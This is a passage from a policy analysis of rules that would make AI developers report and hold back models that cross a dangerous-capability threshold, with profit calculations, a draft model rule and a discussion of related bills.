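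In Stern's study, the FDA cleared follow-on devices faster than pioneers. If the regulator similarly speeds up followers' reviews, clearing them in three months, A loses $540m compared with the equal hold. B gains only $360m, so even its whole gain would not cover A's loss. A better remedy is to speed up the first review too. If every review took three months, A would earn $1,600m.

The shorter review should depend on whether the regulator has published its guidance, not on the order in which developers report. Otherwise A could wait for B to report in month 4, file the next day as a follower and release in month 7, three months before B. A would then earn $940m, $240m more than if it had reported first.

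A common date in month 6 removes B's windfall from the first-only rule, cutting its profit from $1,140m to $340m. But A earns the same as under the first-only rule, because it still waits six months and has no time alone on the market. The calculation assumes that B can build its safeguards in two months and that C has them ready when it crosses. If they need longer, A gets some of its lead back.

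Making rivals wait two months longer than A raises A's profit to $700m, but it also raises the reward for racing. Under the plain common date, A and B earn the same, so neither gains by crossing first. With the head start, A earns $600m more than B, and would even if it had crossed only one day before B. Under an equal hold, a one-day lead is worth about $10m.

The equal hold does not slow the race either, because A earns $1,200m more than B, the same gap as with no rule. A legislature that mainly wants to slow a race might therefore prefer a common date, while one that mainly needs early reports should prefer an equal hold.

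### When B is one month behind

In a closer race where B crosses in month 1 and nothing else changes, the penalty for A falls but the temptation to hide grows.

| Rule | A's profit over 12 months ($m) | B's profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 300 + 8 × 120 + 3 × 60 = 1,440 | 8 × 120 + 3 × 60 = 1,140 |
| First-only rule | 3 × 120 + 3 × 60 − 200 = 340 | 5 × 300 + 3 × 120 + 3 × 60 = 2,040 |
| Equal hold | 300 + 5 × 120 − 200 = 700 | 5 × 120 − 200 = 400 |

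Binding only A now costs it $360m more than an equal hold would, down from $900m, because A had only one month of selling alone to lose. B now gains $900m from the first-only rule compared with no rule, up from $360m, because it has the market to itself for five months instead of two.

If A stays silent until B reports in month 1, it sells alone for six months and earns $2,220m, which is $1,880m more than by reporting first. The gain from waiting was $1,400m when B was four months behind. A close race therefore needs more protection against hiding, although the first-mover penalty alone would suggest it needs less. Under the equal hold, A would lose $300m by waiting for B, compared with $1,200m when B is four months behind, so it still has a reason to report, but a weaker one.

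### Which assumptions drive the ranking

The ranking depends most on how many customers a rival takes from A. If the companies sold to different customers, and each earned $120m a month no matter who else was selling, A would face no first-mover penalty. It would earn $520m under the first-only rule and under every rule in the first table.

The one-year limit makes the equal hold look harsher on B than it is. Under that hold, B earns $40m over one year but $940m over two. Using two years also raises the cost to A of a first-only rule, compared with an equal hold, from $900m to $1,080m, because the longer period includes the months when an equal hold would have kept C off the market. But developers may replace their models several times in two years, and any hold costs more when a model has a short commercial life.

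The result of setting a common date depends on which date is chosen. If it were month 3, A would earn $880m, more than it earns when followers get a faster review, but only if A's safeguards were ready three months early.

### A model rule

The draft rule below uses an equal hold. It leaves the tests and their scores to the regulator, which must publish them before the rule takes effect.

1. Trigger: A model crosses the threshold when it reaches the published score on a listed test of dangerous ability. Developers run the tests every three months, after any large training run and before any release.
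2. Who is bound: The rule covers every company that has spent at least $1bn on AI development in the past three years. It also covers anyone who sells a model at the threshold in the country, wherever the seller is based.
3. Hold: A developer reports a crossing within 72 hours and keeps the model off the market for three months from its report, withdrawing it if it is already on sale. The regulator may extend this to six months, or shorten it, only for every developer at that level. When one developer reports, the others test their best models within 30 days, and only those at the threshold must stop.
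4. Start date: All duties begin on the same day for every company. Models on sale before the legislature published the bill have two months to add safeguards.
5. Confidentiality: The regulator keeps the developer's name secret until the hold ends, unless someone steals the model, it causes serious harm or the developer breaks the hold. It warns exposed organisations within a week and the public within 30 days. Approved defenders may use the model during the hold.
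6. Sanctions: A developer that hides a crossing, or sells the model during a hold, gives up everything it earned by doing so and pays a fine based on worldwide turnover. The fine is lower if it comes forward before an inspector finds the breach. An honest report that proves wrong carries no penalty.
7. Checks: The regulator chooses and pays evaluators, who can see training logs and unreleased models. They confirm or reject each report within two weeks. If they are late, a second team takes over and the model stays off the market.
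8. Expiry: An emergency order against one model ends after 30 days unless the regulator applies it to every equally capable model. The whole rule ends after three years unless the legislature renews it.

Several of these clauses adapt the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte. The bill recalculates every month which companies count as large, so it would cover a fast-growing developer much sooner than California's calendar-year test. However, it requires more than $50m in revenue over three years as well as $1bn in spending, so a company that had raised billions but sold nothing would escape the large-developer duties. The model rule drops the revenue condition. The bill also lets the regulator raise its compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, even though better methods keep reducing the cost of training a dangerous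 model.

The 72-hour deadline comes from the same bill, which applies it to critical safety incidents such as theft of a model or loss of control over it. Like California's law, the bill does not count a test result as an incident, so a drafter who copies the deadline has to add test results to the incidents it covers. The bill's treatment of secrets is worth copying unchanged. A developer that redacts a published report must send the regulator the full version, and one that releases a model confidentially for security reasons can delay publishing its report if it gives the report to the regulator first. Targeted News Service carried Representative Lori Trahan's announcement of an updated version in November, so these details may have changed.

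The White House accord now also has common dates for duties that do not delay any release. Its six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and further dates in January apply to control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The order in which a law's powers begin can matter more. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but note that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. During those months, officials could stop the first dangerous model without having a general rule ready for the second. That gap is much longer than B's lag, or even C's. The model rule's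 expiry clause would close the gap by forcing officials either to extend a halt to equally capable models or to lift it.

The three-year limit on the whole rule has a parallel in Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. An expiry date forces the legislature to revisit thresholds that may be obsolete, but developers close to a threshold near the end of the period may delay a report, hoping the rule will lapse. The legislature should therefore vote on renewal at least a year before the rule ends.

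For the three tests that follow, the regulator has extended the hold to six months for everyone.

### A false alarm

Suppose A reports a crossing in month 0, and two weeks later the evaluators find that its model is below the threshold. A has lost half a month as the only seller, which was worth $150m. B and C have paid for a test but kept working and selling, so A could not have used a false report to keep B off the market.

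That is still a large penalty for honest caution, and it would double if the evaluators took a month. But allowing the model's release when they miss their deadline would be worse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework that does this, because the requirement then binds only if the government's evaluator has enough staff to finish on time. The model rule's second team avoids that problem, but the regulator has to pay for that team.

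In June 2026, the US government had to deal with a disputed alarm without a general rule. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. It argued that the reported jailbreaks were harmless or minor, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, so the alarm may have had some basis.

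Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government had not published the order and that nobody outside the government knew why it had chosen Anthropic. Under the model rule, evaluators would have tried the same jailbreaks on GPT-5.5 and other leading models within weeks. If those models had shown the same dangerous ability, the government would have had to restrict them too or let the order against Anthropic lapse.

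Evaluators would also need an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale with four measures: how much ability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of task it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could find it. The regulator should set the score that triggers action, since the companies designing the scale would benefit from a lenient threshold.

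### A concealed crossing

Now suppose A skips the test and releases its model in month 0. B reports in month 4, which obliges everyone else to test within 30 days, and evaluators expose A in month 5. A withdraws the model, serves its hold and returns in month 11, a month after B's release. Before any penalty, it has earned

5 × 300 + 120 − 200 = $1,420m,

or $180m more than it would have earned honestly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1m for each day of a violation. Five months would cost about $150m, so A would still come out ahead. The model rule takes back the $1,500m that A earned before evaluators caught it, which leaves A $80m down even before the fine.

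The timing of the tests also matters. If the quarterly test in month 3 had exposed A, A would have earned $1,240m before penalties, the same as if it had reported at once.

A may also escape detection altogether. It then sells alone until B's release in month 10 and earns $3,240m. If p is the chance that evaluators catch it in month 5, and the regulator takes back its profit but imposes no fine, breaking the rule pays

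(1 − p) × 3,240 − p × 80.

This falls below the $1,240m an honest developer gets once p exceeds about 60%. The three independent checks considered earlier would together raise p to 66%, so taking back the profit would be just enough. With only one check, p would be 30%, and the regulator would also need to impose a fine of about $3.35bn. A legislature that can't impose fines of that size should fund evaluators instead.

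### An unbound foreign rival

Suppose C is a foreign company that crosses in month 6, which is roughly how far the best Chinese models lag. If half of each company's profit again comes from the home market, making C wait before selling there raises A's profit from $400m to $820m. That is still well below the $1,240m A would earn if C faced the same hold everywhere.

An open-weight model is the harder case because the rule can't keep it out. A's profit is back to $400m, and B, which must wait until month 10, will argue that its hold no longer protects anyone. If the regulator agrees and releases B in month 6, B will have been held for two months and A for six. A's profit then falls by $240m to $160m, the same as B's.

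Worse, A may foresee this. If it expects every hold to end when C arrives, it earns $160m whether it reports in month 0 or waits to report with B in month 4. Even a small risk of bad publicity would then be enough to make it wait. If B's hold will run its full length, A earns $480m more by reporting at once than by waiting.

The model rule therefore keeps B on hold until month 10. For four months, customers can't buy B's model while a similar one is free to download, and the public may gain little safety in return. A regulator could reduce this burden without shortening B's hold by testing C's model and relaxing, for both A and B, any safeguard that C's model has made pointless.

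Slowing C down would help both domestic companies. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) presents the Banks–Schiff bill partly as a way for AI companies to share information about foreign attempts to distil their models. The regulator also needs to know how quickly C is catching up. According to the Office of Representative George Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how well AI systems can develop their successors. The centre could extend that work to foreign models.

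### Questions for judging a proposed rule

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is about the laws in California, New York and Illinois. None of these laws imposes a hold, so the questions about holds matter for them only if officials can add one later.

- Which result triggers the duty, and would two competent evaluators agree that a model had reached it?
- What must the second developer do when it crosses, and is that easier than what the first had to do?
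- How long is the hold compared with the lag of the nearest rival, both at home and abroad?
- What does the leader earn by reporting now, by waiting for a rival to report, and by skipping the test?
- What is the largest penalty a court would realistically impose, and how likely is the regulator to discover a breach?
- How much more does a developer earn by crossing a day before its rival?
- If the regulator is late, does the model stay off the market, and do later developers face the same delay?
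- If the regulator eases its terms, do developers already on hold benefit?
- Who learns the developer's name, and when?
- Can evaluators examine an unreleased model if the developer objects?
- Does an emergency order name a company or describe an ability, and what happens when it expires?
- What will the regulator do when an equally capable model appears that it cannot control?
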